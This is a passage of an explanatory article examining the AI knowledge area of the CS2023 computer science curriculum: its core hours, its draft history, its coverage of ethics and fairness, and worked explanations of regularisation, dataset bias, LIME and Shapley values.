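# AI safety, robustness and societal risk in the artificial intelligence area of the CS2023 computer science curriculum

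## What CS2023 is and how its artificial intelligence area is organised

Computer Science Curricula 2023 (CS2023) is a set of guidelines for undergraduate computer science degrees. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society (IEEE-CS) and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) wrote it together, with AAAI taking part in the series for the first time. The final report, ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI's *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), is dated January 2024. ACM issued the first such guidelines in 1968 and revised them in 1978. IEEE-CS joined for the 1991 edition, and further editions followed in 2001, 2008 (an interim revision) and 2013, according to ACM's *Introduction to CS2023*. CS2023 replaces the 2013 edition, known as CS2013.

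CS2023 is a model curriculum. It lists what a degree should contain and estimates the teaching time, and university departments can use it to design their own courses or check them for gaps. It leaves teaching methods to the instructors. Eaton and Epstein write in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* (2024) that research universities, liberal arts colleges and community colleges around the world use the guidelines, and that the guidelines heavily influence what computer science students have to take. Both helped to write CS2023, and they don't say how many institutions have adopted it, so this is an insiders' judgement, though probably a fair one given that the series has run for over fifty years.

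CS2023 does not bind universities. ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model*, the chapter that defines the terms, describes some topics as ones that every graduate "must know", but it also calls its course plans suggestive and its skill levels recommended, and departments are expected to adapt both to local needs. ACM and IEEE Computer Society's *Computer Science Curricula 2013* provides a precedent for not taking "must" too literally. Its task force conceded that many strong degrees lacked at least an hour of the material that earlier editions had called core, and thought it misleading to treat those degrees as something other than computer science. A "required" topic in CS2023 is therefore one that a department has to teach if it wants to follow the guidelines.

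### Areas, units and the status of a topic

CS2023 divides computer science into 17 knowledge areas, including Artificial Intelligence; Security; Operating Systems; and Society, Ethics, and the Profession. Knowledge areas are subject divisions rather than courses, so one course can draw on several areas, and a single area can be the basis for several courses. Each area is divided into knowledge units, which list topics and learning outcomes. The learning outcomes describe what a student should be able to do with the topics.

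Every topic has one of three labels. Every computer science graduate should know the CS Core topics. KA Core topics ("KA" for knowledge area) are recommended for studying an area in more depth. Non-core topics are optional; earlier drafts called them electives. A department may teach the KA Core of some areas in great detail and that of others minimally or not at all, so a student whose department concentrates on networks and operating systems, for example, may never study a given KA Core topic in AI. Eaton and Epstein call KA Core topics "essential" for those who study an area in depth, which is a little stronger than the official "recommended".

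Core hours are the minimum classroom time for a unit's core topics, whatever the teaching method. They exclude the time students spend on exercises and reading afterwards. The CS Core totals 270 hours across all 17 areas. ACM assumes a typical course of around 40 hours, so the compulsory part of the model degree would fit into just under seven courses.

Overfitting, a standard topic in machine learning, shows how the labels work. A model overfits when it matches the accidents of its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The topic sits in the Artificial Intelligence area, in the unit Machine Learning, which has the short name AI-ML. In Eaton, Dodds, Epstein and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the AI chapter of the final report, it turns up under all three labels. The CS Core version (AI-ML: 4, in the report's numbering) covers the problem itself and the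 idea of controlling how complex a solution may become, with a note that intuition is enough. The KA Core version (AI-ML: 10.c) asks for the mathematical formulation of regularisation, a standard remedy. In its usual textbook form, for a linear model, the learner picks the weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - w\cdot x_i\right)^2 + \lambda R(w)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th training input, $y_i$ is the correct answer for it, and $R(w)$ is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. At zero, the model is free to chase every quirk of the $n$ examples; as it rises, the model has to give up some accuracy on them in exchange for smaller weights. The Non-core version (AI-ML: 19) adds the calculations for two particular penalties, the sum of the squared weights (L2) and the sum of their absolute values (L1), along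 with the "curse of dimensionality", the way in which data grow sparse as the number of input features increases.

So every graduate should have heard of overfitting, a student who goes further into AI should be able to write down a remedy, and the detailed calculations are up to the department. The hours are tight at each level. Machine Learning has four CS Core hours for nine CS Core topics, including overfitting, so each topic gets less than half an hour on average.

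CS2023 also grades how well a student should command a topic. There are four skill levels, and ACM attaches a list of verbs to each:

- Explain: define, describe, identify, summarise and similar verbs. This level is the prerequisite for the other three.
- Apply: for example calculate, measure, test, train.
- Evaluate: for example compare, criticise, assess, choose.
- Develop: for example design, construct, integrate, write.

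The following tasks, all about overfitting, illustrate the four levels. At the Explain level, a student could recognise overfitting from a plot of training progress. At the Apply level, the student could train a classifier and measure the gap between its accuracy on training data and on held-out data. At the Evaluate level, the student could compare two remedies on the same dataset and defend a choice between them. At the Develop level, the student could design a training procedure that limits overfitting. The two learning outcomes in the AI chapter that name overfitting use the verbs "identify", "describe" and "explain", so neither goes beyond the Explain level.

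Two irregularities make it harder to tell what the AI area asks of students. CS2013 gave a skill level after each learning outcome. CS2023 dropped these tags because the verb usually shows the level, but "implement", which the AI subcommittee (the eight volunteers who wrote the chapter) uses repeatedly, is missing from all four verb lists. The second irregularity is more serious. ACM describes learning outcomes as grouped under CS Core and KA Core headings, but the AI chapter gives a single list per unit and labels only one outcome, on a game-playing method called minimax search. The list of topics is therefore the only reliable guide to whether something is required, and the outcomes are in any case titled "illustrative".

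### The twelve AI units and their hours

The AI area has 12 knowledge units, five of which have core hours. Fundamental Issues introduces the field, the concept of an agent and the kinds of problems that AI methods suit. Search treats problem-solving as exploring a graph of possible states. Fundamental Knowledge Representation and Reasoning covers probabilistic reasoning and ways of encoding facts. Machine Learning has the most topics of the five. Applications and Societal Impact (AI-SEP) covers applied case studies, the generative models now in public use, and social and ethical questions.

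The other seven units are entirely Non-core: Agents and Cognitive Systems, Logical Representation and Reasoning, Natural Language Processing, Perception and Computer Vision, Planning, Probabilistic Representation and Reasoning, and Robotics. A student can complete a degree that fully follows CS2023 without studying any of them. Three of the five core units (Fundamental Issues, Search and Machine Learning) also contain some Non-core topics.

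The hours below appear beside those of the corresponding CS2013 units. Tier 2 was the second of two classes of core material in CS2013.

| Knowledge unit | CS Core hours | KA Core hours | CS2013 Tier 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental Issues | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Search | 2, plus 3 under Algorithmic Foundations | 6 | 4 |
| Fundamental Knowledge Representation and Reasoning | 1, plus 1 under Mathematical and Statistical Foundations | 2 | 3 |
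| Machine Learning | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Applications and Societal Impact | 3 | 3 | no such unit |
| Total | 12, plus 4 under other areas | 18 | 10 |

Sources give the AI area's CS Core as either 12 or 16 hours, and both are correct, depending on whether they include four hours that overlap with other knowledge areas. Three of these hours cover uninformed search (methods such as breadth-first search, which explore a graph without any information about where the goal is), and one covers probability. The official table counts them under algorithms and mathematics to avoid double counting, which leaves 12 hours for AI. Eaton and Epstein include them and report 16 hours, or 5.93% of the 270 CS Core hours. This percentage is valid because the 270 hours include the four shared hours once. However, a lecturer can teach breadth-first search or Bayes' theorem without mentioning AI, and on the stricter count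 of 12 hours the share is 4.4%.

Most knowledge areas in CS2023 have a unit on society, ethics and the profession. ACM explains that the task force assigned core topics and hours for these matters only in the separate knowledge area of that name, so that departments could spread them over their courses as they liked. The AI area nevertheless has three CS Core hours of its own for Applications and Societal Impact.

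Each area also comes with course packages, which are suggested courses built from knowledge units. The AI chapter has four: Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, Robotics, and Introduction to Data Science. The general Artificial Intelligence course takes 38 hours, slightly more than the 34 that the CS Core and KA Core require together. Compared with the two cores, it gives Machine Learning 12 hours instead of 10 and adds 5 hours for the optional probability unit. It gives Search 9 hours instead of 11, and Applications and Societal Impact 4 instead of 6, with the advice to integrate those 4 hours throughout the course. A department that adopts the package unchanged would need to cover those missing hours elsewhere.

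### The starting point in CS2013

CS2013 called the area "Intelligent Systems" and gave it a much less secure place in the degree. It split its core into Tier 1, 165 hours that every programme should teach in full, and Tier 2, another 143 hours that programmes should teach nearly in full. ACM and IEEE Computer Society gave Intelligent Systems no hours in Tier 1 and ten in Tier 2. The area's text, still on the CS2023 website as ACM's *AI – CS2013 Version*, divides the ten hours among four units and mentions ethics once, in an elective line on "philosophical and ethical issues".

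CS2013 recommended that a programme aim to cover 90 to 100% of Tier 2 topics and set 80% as the minimum. Eaton and Epstein write that it required the ten AI hours of roughly 80% of computer science majors, but the percentage applied to topics within each degree, not to students. The actual rule was looser on AI than the one they describe. If coverage is counted in hours, as the 2013 task force did when it worked out the size of the core, a department that dropped Intelligent Systems altogether would still have taught 133 of the 143 Tier 2 hours, or 93%. A degree could therefore meet the recommended Tier 2 coverage without including any AI.

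It also makes the step from ten Tier 2 hours to 18 KA Core hours hard to interpret. Most students were supposed to see Tier 2 material, whereas a department can skip the KA Core of any area it does not specialise in. Eaton and Epstein nonetheless treat the two classes as roughly equivalent. A cleaner comparison uses only the hours that every conforming programme must teach. For AI these rose from none to 16, while the smallest permissible core for the whole degree fell from about 279 hours (Tier 1 plus 80% of Tier 2) to 270.

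### The drafts

The CS2023 task force published its drafts as it went along, so it is possible to see when a topic entered the AI area and under which label. Five versions matter here:

- February 2022. ACM's *AI – SIGCSE 2022 Version* (2022) takes its name from ACM's annual conference on computer science education. It still uses the CS2013 tiers, with 14 hours in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1, and the subcommittee had left most of the elective units as they were in 2013.
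- Alpha, July 2022. ACM's *AI Version Alpha* (2022) is the first AI draft with the labels CS Core and KA Core, at ten hours each.
- Beta, March 2023. ACM's *AI Version Beta* (2023) has 11 CS Core and 13 KA Core hours. The subcommittee had by then folded the separate "basic" and "advanced" units on search and on machine learning into one unit each, which brought the number of units from 14 down to the present 12.
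- Gamma, September 2023. ACM's *AI Version Gamma* (2023) is the draft that the subcommittee sent to AAAI's members for comment.
- The final report, January 2024. The introductory chapters on the project's website cite web pages accessed in March 2024, so some editing went on after the date on the title page.

Revision reports accompany the drafts, and in them the subcommittee answers the main comments on a draft one at a time. For instance, ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) records comments from October 2023 and the changes the subcommittee then made in a "delta version". The reports do not list every change. The subcommittee accepted minor edits directly and made others on its own initiative, so an unlisted change may still have come from a reader's comment.

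### A small core with a ten-year life

Eaton and Epstein name two constraints that shaped the AI area. One is that CS2023 has to work for large research universities as well as for community colleges and small liberal arts departments, which have few teachers and course slots to spare. ACM's *Executive Summary* accordingly describes the CS Core as "kept to a minimum". Large departments and employers pushed for a bigger core, small departments pushed for a smaller one, and Eaton and Epstein concede that the outcome is "one-size-fits-none". They ask readers to treat the hours as a minimum and encourage departments with more room to exceed them.

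The effect is visible in the drafts. With the overlapping hours included, the CS Core of the AI area grew from 13 hours in the Alpha draft to 15 in Beta and 16 in the final report. The KA Core grew from 10 to 13 to 18, so most of the growth went into the part of the curriculum that a department can decline. If a topic appears only in the KA Core or lower down, the subcommittee may still have thought it important but had no compulsory hour to give it.

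The second constraint is time. The guidelines are supposed to last about ten years, until the next full revision, but the field was changing even while the subcommittee was writing. In the 18 months or so between the first and last drafts, large language models and other generative systems came into wide use, and the subcommittee had to work them into the core. Its general approach was to build the area around essential techniques and ideas and let instructors choose current applications to go with them.

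Its other answer was a notice near the front of the chapter, under the heading "Consider recent AI advances when using this curriculum". The notice is absent from the Beta draft and present in Gamma, which dates it to the middle months of 2023. Eaton, Dodds and colleagues say there that the text is as current as they could make it in 2023 and predict that the rapid changes will continue. They call it "imperative" that those who teach AI understand current advances and consider whether to teach them. The notice does not require anyone to add a particular topic and provides no extra hours, so an instructor who wants to include something newer than 2023 has to fit it into the existing hours or persuade the department to go beyond the minimum.

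## Ethics, fairness and societal impact

CS2023 covers the ethics of AI in three places, all of them CS Core. Most of the material is in the unit Applications and Societal Impact (AI-SEP). The Machine Learning unit has a topic called "Ethics for Machine Learning", and Fundamental Issues has one line on the economic, societal and ethical impact of AI.

### What every graduate should learn

AI-SEP has three CS Core topics in the final text of *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*:

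- One application of AI in a particular field, such as medicine, education or social media (AI-SEP: 1). Students formulate it as an AI problem, check whether the data are available and clean, look for bias, and assess what the application would do to society.
- Generative models already in public use (AI-SEP: 2). Students get a high-level overview of image generators and large language models, their uses and their shortcomings.
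- An overview of the societal impact of AI (AI-SEP: 3). It has six subtopics: ethics; fairness; trust and explainability; privacy and the use of training data; human autonomy and oversight, together with regulation; and sustainability.

The CS Core version of Ethics for Machine Learning (AI-ML: 9) has only two lines. One recommends real data, real scenarios and case studies, and the other covers "dataset/algorithmic/evaluation bias and unintended consequences".

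The chapter does not define these three kinds of bias, but a bank that trains a model to predict who will repay a loan could run into all of them. Dataset bias comes from the records. The bank only knows about repayment by people it lent to in the past, so if it used to turn away applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the model learns little about them. Algorithmic bias comes from the learning method. If 900 of 1,000 training records belong to one group and 100 to another, a method that minimises the average error has more to gain from a slight improvement on the large group than from a much bigger one on the small group. Evaluation bias comes from the test. Suppose the test data have the same 900 to 100 split, and the model is wrong 5% of the time on the large group and 30% of the time on the small one. The overall error is

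$$\frac{900 \times 0.05 + 100 \times 0.30}{1000} = 7.5\%$$

so the bank sees a model with 92.5% accuracy and misses the problem unless it measures each group separately.

Fairness is harder to teach because it has several competing definitions, and the chapter doesn't choose between them. Suppose that 60 of every 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 30 of every 100 in group B. Demographic parity, a common definition, requires the same approval rate for both groups. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among the people who would repay. If a bank could predict repayment perfectly and approved everyone who would repay and no one else, it would satisfy equal opportunity. But it would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B, which violates demographic parity. To equalise the approval rates, the bank would have to refuse people in A who would repay, or lend to people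 in B who would not.

Sustainability is ambiguous in a different way, because the chapter uses the word both for a field in which students might apply AI, with land use as the example, and for a societal impact of AI. The second use presumably refers to the energy and materials that AI systems consume, but the chapter doesn't specify this.

ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI recommend the skill levels Explain and Evaluate for AI-SEP and for machine learning ethics. A student should therefore be able to judge a case as well as define the terms. The organizations go further in the same report's chapter on teaching, where they urge educators to make all students "well-versed" in the ethical and societal side of AI.

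### What the other two levels add

The KA Core of AI-SEP adds an application from a second field and a closer look at how generative models work. It repeats the six societal subtopics word for word, under the heading "analysis and discussion" instead of the CS Core's "overview". A student who goes on to the KA Core therefore gets more depth but no new societal subjects. AI-SEP has no Non-core topics.

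In Machine Learning, the KA Core version of the ethics topic (AI-ML: 16) adds privacy, fairness, intellectual property and explainability. The Non-core version (AI-ML: 35) goes back to bias, privacy and fairness "in depth" and adds trust. Fairness and privacy are therefore CS Core as societal issues but only KA Core as matters for someone who builds a machine learning model. The AI chapter names intellectual property only at the KA Core level. A lecturer could bring in copyright under the CS Core phrase "usage of training data", but the topic as written does not require it.

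Two optional units also contain ethical topics. Robotics includes legal liability and effects on work, and Agents and Cognitive Systems includes the ethics of AI that interacts with people. Neither Natural Language Processing nor Perception and Computer Vision has any, which is odd given how much public argument face recognition has caused.

Several of the topics come with a "See also" pointer to Society, Ethics, and the Profession (SEP), the knowledge area that covers these matters for computing as a whole:

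| Societal subtopic in AI-SEP | SEP units that the pointer names | CS Core hours of those units |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Social Context | 3 |
| Fairness | Privacy and Civil Liberties; Diversity, Equity, Inclusion and Accessibility | 2 and 2 |
| Trust and explainability | Social Context | 3 |
| Privacy and use of training data | Privacy and Civil Liberties | 2 |
| Autonomy, oversight and regulation | Social Context | 3 |
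| Sustainability | Sustainability | 1 |

The four SEP units together have eight CS Core hours, which every student should take. An AI lecturer can reasonably hope that the class has already heard about topics such as privacy law, and can spend the time on issues specific to AI.

The AI chapter never refers to Methods for Ethical Analysis, an SEP unit with two CS Core hours that teaches students how to reason about an ethical question. None of the chapter's four course packages has an SEP unit among its prerequisites. In the SEP committee's preamble, ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI observe that nobody expects students to write a proof by induction before taking discrete mathematics, yet departments often expect ethical analysis from students who have had no training in it. One of the learning outcomes in AI-SEP is to "analyze the societal impact" of a real application. Students on a conforming degree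 will have studied the methods for doing so by graduation, but perhaps not before the AI course.

### How the hours grew, and what had to fit into them

The unit has been in every draft since February 2022, but its hours and contents changed a good deal. The February draft, ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Area* (2022), gave it two Tier 2 hours and included three societal subtopics (ethics, fairness, and trust and explainability) but no generative models. ACM's Alpha draft that July, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Area* (2022), cut the required part to one CS Core hour and added two KA Core hours.

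In the September 2023 Gamma draft of *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the unit had two hours at each level. The Beta draft has the same totals for the whole AI area, so the unit probably already had these hours in March 2023. By then, the subcommittee had added generative models and doubled the number of societal subtopics to six. The appendix to the Gamma draft still listed only the original three, probably because the subcommittee had not yet updated it. In the final report, the unit has three hours at each level.

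The last column of the table below roughly measures how crowded the unit was. It divides the required time equally among the unit's main topics, then divides the share for societal impact equally among its subtopics. ACM does not prescribe any such division.

| Draft | Hours for the unit | Main topics | Societal subtopics | Ethics in Machine Learning | Minutes per societal subtopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
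| February 2022 | 2 Tier 2 | 2 | 3 | none | 20 |
| Alpha, July 2022 | 1 CS Core, 2 KA Core | 2 | 3 | KA Core | 10 |
| Gamma, September 2023 | 2 CS Core, 2 KA Core | 3 | 6 | all three levels | 7 |
| Final, January 2024 | 3 CS Core, 3 KA Core | 3 | 6 | all three levels | 10 |

On this measure, each societal subtopic got no extra time when the CS Core hours tripled between Alpha and the final report, because the additional hours went to new material. Ten minutes is about enough to explain the conflict between the two definitions of fairness above, but it leaves little time for students to try evaluating anything.

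An even split, which gives societal impact 60 of the 180 minutes, is a harsh assumption. Weighting the unit by its lettered subtopics (five under the application, two under generative models and six under societal impact) would give societal impact about 83 minutes. The application also includes bias and an assessment of societal implications, so much of the time spent on it is ethics teaching too. Eaton and Epstein expect a CS Core class to work through the societal issues with one specific application. A lecturer who uses the loan model to teach data cleaning, bias, fairness and privacy could cover technical content and ethics together for most of the three hours. The lecturer would have to plan the teaching that way, though, and still leave time for generative models.

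The ethics topic in Machine Learning would add about 27 minutes on an even split of that unit's hours.

### One extra hour, two explanations

The last increase, from two hours to three at both levels, followed the comments of October 2023. One commenter liked the draft but wanted "a bit more emphasis on the ethical issues". Another wanted more on how generative models work, including attention (the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its input against one another) and foundation models (large models trained on broad data that developers then adapt to many tasks). In the Gamma revision report, ACM cites the added hour in its replies to both commenters. In the reply on ethics, ACM says that the hour adds depth to generative models and ethics. In the reply on generative models, it presents the hour as making room for them and does not mention ethics.

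Eaton and Epstein later described the result more generously, writing that the request for more ethics led to "additional hours devoted to ethics and the societal implications of AI" and that the complaint about outdated methods led to more hours for deep learning and generative models. These were not separate additions for AI-SEP, though their account implies they were. The KA Core of Machine Learning did grow from four hours to six in the same revision.

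A comparison of the Gamma and final texts partly supports their description, at least for the required level. The material on attention and foundation models went into the KA Core. The CS Core topic on generative models became slightly lighter, because the subcommittee removed the words "how they work" from it. The CS Core application topic gained an assessment of societal implications and a line on badly specified problems. The extra CS Core hour therefore seems to have gone mostly to applications and ethics, and much of the extra KA Core hour to generative models. This is an inference from the topic lists, and a lecturer can still spend the hour on language models.

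### The course package did not follow

The suggested Artificial Intelligence course still gives AI-SEP four hours instead of six, probably through an oversight. The Gamma draft of *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* suggests a course with the same hours for each unit as the current one, and in that draft the two cores of AI-SEP did total four hours. Search likewise has nine hours in both the suggested course and the Gamma cores. The subcommittee apparently raised the core hours without updating the course. Updating both units would lengthen the course from 38 hours to 42, slightly above ACM's typical length.

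The shortfall affects only the KA Core. The package's four hours cover the three CS Core hours, so a department that adopts it can still teach everything the guidelines require. The other packages in the AI chapter include similar amounts of AI-SEP, with four hours in the Machine Learning course and three each in Robotics and Introduction to Data Science.

Other courses in the degree may also provide some of the missing time. Eaton and Epstein think it may be more realistic to teach the AI core inside existing required courses than in a separate one, for instance by putting machine learning into a final-year project. The Security chapter of the final report suggests a computer security course that includes one hour of AI-SEP. But ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI also list AI-SEP among the units that could absorb Security's own six CS Core hours. A department that did this would have even more to fit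 into the same few classes.

### Should ethics have its own unit?

ACM's *Version Beta Revision Report* contains three comments in which reviewers asked for a knowledge unit on ethics alone. In one, the reviewer proposed a unit on "AI Ethics and Societal Impact" along with several other new units, and also wanted ethical issues in every unit. In another, the reviewer proposed cutting back Search to make room for ethical AI. The most detailed comment is a plan for a whole degree in AI, in which "Ethical Implications of AI" has the same weight as "Applications and Societal Impact".

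The subcommittee refused all three. It said that ethics belonged with applications in AI-SEP, that lecturers should bring it into all topics, and that any unit with ethical issues of its own already listed them. The last claim was too optimistic, because the Gamma draft had no ethics topic in Agents or Robotics. The subcommittee added one to each only after commenters complained in October 2023.

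Eaton and Epstein give the fullest defence of the decision. They argue that a separate unit could encourage departments to teach ethics in its own class session, away from the techniques. They also point out that the same technique raises different issues in different uses. A language model that writes dialogue for a video game can do little harm when it makes something up, but one that summarises legal texts for a trial defence could put someone in prison. Students who study both cases can see which technical choices matter and why. This is a good argument for teaching ethics through applications. The loan example also supports it, since it's hard to explain evaluation bias to someone who doesn't know what a test set is.

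It is a weaker argument against a separate unit, because a course can mix knowledge units freely. Search and Machine Learning are separate units, and nobody thinks this stops a lecturer from mentioning one while teaching the other. The subcommittee relied on this point when a commenter wanted ethical issues listed next to the topic on working with data. ACM replied that the curriculum covers what to teach and leaves the grouping and order to instructors. By the same reasoning, a separate ethics unit would not oblige anyone to teach ethics separately. The subcommittee could have attached its advice on integration, which is just a note at the head of AI-SEP, to an ethics unit instead.

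A separate unit would also have protected the time for ethics. When generative models were added to AI-SEP, they had to share the two hours already given to ethics, so an even split left each societal subtopic with seven minutes instead of ten. The risk of a separate unit, which Eaton and Epstein describe, is that a department with a two-hour ethics unit may schedule a guest lecture and consider ethics covered.

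Which risk is greater depends on how departments and students behave, and Eaton and Epstein cite no study of either. Their case is that a separate unit in the guidelines leads departments to isolate ethics in their courses, and that students learn less from isolated teaching. A survey of syllabuses could check the first claim. To test the second, a department could give two groups of students the same number of hours on ethics, one in separate sessions and the other within technical classes, and see months later which group notices an ethical problem in a technical assignment that doesn't mention one. Without such evidence, the argument for integration is plausible but unproven, and so is the claim that a separate unit would do better.

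The SEP committee takes a position between the two, holding that its material is best taught through a combination of technical courses, dedicated courses and project work. It thinks that offering only a dedicated course without a strong practical reason would go against the spirit of the recommendations, partly because students might conclude that technical work has no ethical side. But it concedes that Methods for Ethical Analysis does not fit easily into other subjects. ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI publish both views in one report, and the committee's seems more sensible, because students can pick up the ethical issues of a loan model in a machine learning class but probably need some separate time to learn how to argue about them.

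The AI chapter's advice is also milder than its authors' later summary. Eaton and Epstein write that the guidelines "insist" on teaching societal issues in the context of applications, but the note in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends this "whenever possible".

### Smaller requests about ethics

Reviewers also asked for more specific text. One wanted AI-SEP to list application areas and the main ethical issues in each. The subcommittee declined in order to leave instructors as much freedom as possible. In ACM's *Version Alpha Revision Report*, a reviewer proposed a learning outcome on how AI could help with climate change, poverty and the other subjects of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The subcommittee liked the goals as a source of examples but thought they belonged in a supplementary document.

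The Gamma revision report has ten comments mainly about ethics, and the subcommittee acted on six of them. Besides the extra hour in AI-SEP, it added ethics topics to Agents and Robotics, an ethical clause to one Agents learning outcome, and intellectual property and explainability to Machine Learning. The commenter who prompted this last change had asked for an item "c" in the "AI-ML core". In the Gamma draft, the CS Core version of the ethics topic ended at "b" and the KA Core version already had a "c", so the commenter probably wanted the item in the CS Core, which is compulsory. The subcommittee put both subjects in the KA Core instead.

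The sixth change came from a commenter who noticed that none of the learning outcomes for Machine Learning referred to ethics. ACM agreed and added an outcome to the final text: given a real application of machine learning, students should describe the ethical issues in the choice of data, preprocessing, algorithm and presentation of results. The addition is useful because it ties ethics to the decisions students make while building a model. However, "describe" belongs to the Explain level, which is below the Evaluate level that the report recommends for the same topic.

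The subcommittee gave similar reasons for all four refusals. For example, it did not want to expand the mention of ethics in Fundamental Issues because that unit is only an introduction, with a single KA Core hour. It also declined to add ethics to the AI-SEP outcomes on designing an AI solution and on the failures of generative models. It hoped students would raise ethical issues there without a prompt, which is a lot to expect when they may have had ten minutes on each issue.

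### The task of critiquing a biased model

The Gamma draft of *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also contained an exercise that fits the subcommittee's idea of integration well. Task AI9 was to critique a deployed machine learning model for potential bias "and correct the issues". With the loan model, a student might compare the error rates for the two groups, trace the difference to the shortage of records for the smaller group, collect or reweight data, and measure again. The task draws on both Machine Learning and AI-SEP, and the draft marked it as CS Core.

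The final report keeps the task word for word as Task Applications3 but drops its core label. The task is now one of the sample competency specifications, which are examples of what a graduate might do at work. ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI offer these samples as a starting point for departments that want to write their own, so the task is optional even though the topics behind it are CS Core. A shorter list of sample tasks in the same report includes an essay on the effects of dataset bias and how to reduce them.

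The report lists only one skill, Explain, for the bias task, but the task requires more. ACM's scheme places "criticize" at the Evaluate level and "modify" at the Develop level, and a student cannot correct a biased model without changing the model or its data. A department that uses the exercise should probably plan for the higher levels and the extra class time they take.

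## Explainability and interpretability

Explainability is the ability to give people reasons for a model's output, such as telling a rejected loan applicant which facts counted against her. Interpretability is the study of how the model arrives at that output. CS2023 covers both ideas in general terms in the CS Core, but the explanation methods it names are Non-core. Graduates of a degree that follows CS2023 should therefore know that a loan model can be hard to explain, but they may have no practice in explaining one.

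### What each level contains

The topics are spread over two units and were added across five versions of the text. The statuses below come from the final version, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

| Topic | Status | First version with the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Trust/explainability as a societal impact (AI-SEP: 3.c and 6.c) | CS Core and KA Core | February 2022 |
| Understanding what a model is doing and where it falls short (AI-ML: 7.e) | CS Core | Alpha, July 2022 |
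| Visualisation of learned features (AI-ML: 12.c) | KA Core | Alpha, July 2022 |
| Trust/explainability in machine learning ethics (AI-ML: 35.c) | Non-core | Beta, March 2023 |
| Feature importance, with LIME and Shapley values as examples (AI-ML: 31.a) | Non-core | Gamma, 2023 |
| Interpretable models and representations (AI-ML: 31.b) | Non-core | Gamma, 2023 |
| Explainability in machine learning ethics (AI-ML: 16.e) | KA Core | Final, January 2024 |

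The CS Core topic in Machine Learning is the more demanding of the two compulsory ones. It is part of model evaluation, and students should learn why it is important to understand what a model is doing, its pitfalls and the implications of its decisions. The appendix to the Gamma draft of *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* put the whole evaluation topic at the levels Apply, Develop and Evaluate, so the subcommittee intended practical work. But on an even split, model evaluation gets less than half an hour, and this is one of its five subtopics, so it gets about five minutes, which is enough for a warning and perhaps one example.

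Visualisation of learned features is the only KA Core topic about looking inside a trained network. In an image classifier, a student might pick one unit and collect the pictures that activate it most strongly. Units near the input tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to textures or parts of objects. This gives some idea of what the network has learned, but it doesn't show how the network combines the units' activations to reach a decision.

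Explainability appears in the AI-SEP learning outcome on analysing the societal impact of an application, but in none of the 17 learning outcomes for Machine Learning. The suggested Machine Learning course goes further, since its objective includes the ability to "explain how to interpret the resulting models". The course gives the Machine Learning unit 32 hours, which is enough time to cover the optional methods, but departments don't have to offer it.

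### How the methods and the KA Core topic got in

The subcommittee added "Explainable / interpretable machine learning" between the Beta and Gamma drafts. Nobody requested it in the major comments listed in ACM's revision report on Beta. ACM's *Principles and Processes* (2024) describes a survey of 182 educators in July and August 2023, but that survey covered core topics, and this topic has never been core. The subcommittee probably added it on its own initiative or in response to a comment too minor to log.

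Explainability became a KA Core topic after the subcommittee guessed at, and may have misunderstood, a comment. In October 2023, the commenter whose request brought intellectual property into Machine Learning also listed "oversimplification". The subcommittee replied in ACM's Gamma revision report that it did not know exactly what this meant. It suggested that the commenter might mean that a prediction leaves out context, or that people have no way to investigate the reasons for it. It then added explainability instead.

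Explainability fits the second guess but not the first. Suppose a loan model counts missed payments but has no information about why the borrower missed them. An applicant who spent those months in hospital could receive an accurate explanation ("two missed payments") and still have good grounds for complaint, because the fault lies in what the bank recorded. If the commenter meant this kind of oversimplification, the change did not address it. The addition was still worthwhile, because without it explainability as a machine learning topic would have stayed Non-core, and the KA Core would have covered it only as a societal issue.

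### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It explains one prediction at a time and needs no access to the inside of the model. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a low probability of repaying. An analyst would use LIME as follows:

1. Generate a large number of variants of the applicant by randomly changing her income, age, debts and so on.
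2. Run the bank's model on every variant and record the probabilities.
3. Give each variant a weight according to how closely it resembles the real applicant.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with only a few features, to the weighted results.
5. Read the coefficients of the simple model as the explanation. A large negative coefficient on debt means that, for people much like her, more debt lowers the predicted probability.

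In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $x$ is the applicant, $z$ runs over the variants, $f$ is the bank's model, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. This looks much like the formula for regularisation, with one important difference: the target is the bank's prediction and not the correct answer. LIME can therefore give an excellent explanation of a prediction that is wrong.

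LIME's explanations are also local, so they can differ from one applicant to another. Suppose the predicted probability rises with income up to $40,000 a year and is flat above that. LIME will correctly show that income matters for an applicant who earns $30,000 and hardly matters for one who earns $90,000. The result also depends on how quickly the analyst makes the weights fall with distance, so two competent analysts can explain the same decision differently. With a wide enough neighbourhood around the $90,000 applicant, variants who earn less than $40,000 start to count, and income becomes important again.

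### How Shapley values work

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. To explain a prediction, the analyst treats the features as the team and the prediction's difference from a baseline as the winnings.

Take a loan model with two features, income and repayment history. Its average prediction is a 30% chance of repayment, and for one applicant it predicts 90%, so there are 0.6 points to share out. Write $v$ for the rise above the average when the model has only some of the features to work with:

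- neither feature: $v = 0$
- income alone: $v = 0.3$
- repayment history alone: $v = 0.1$
- both: $v = 0.6$

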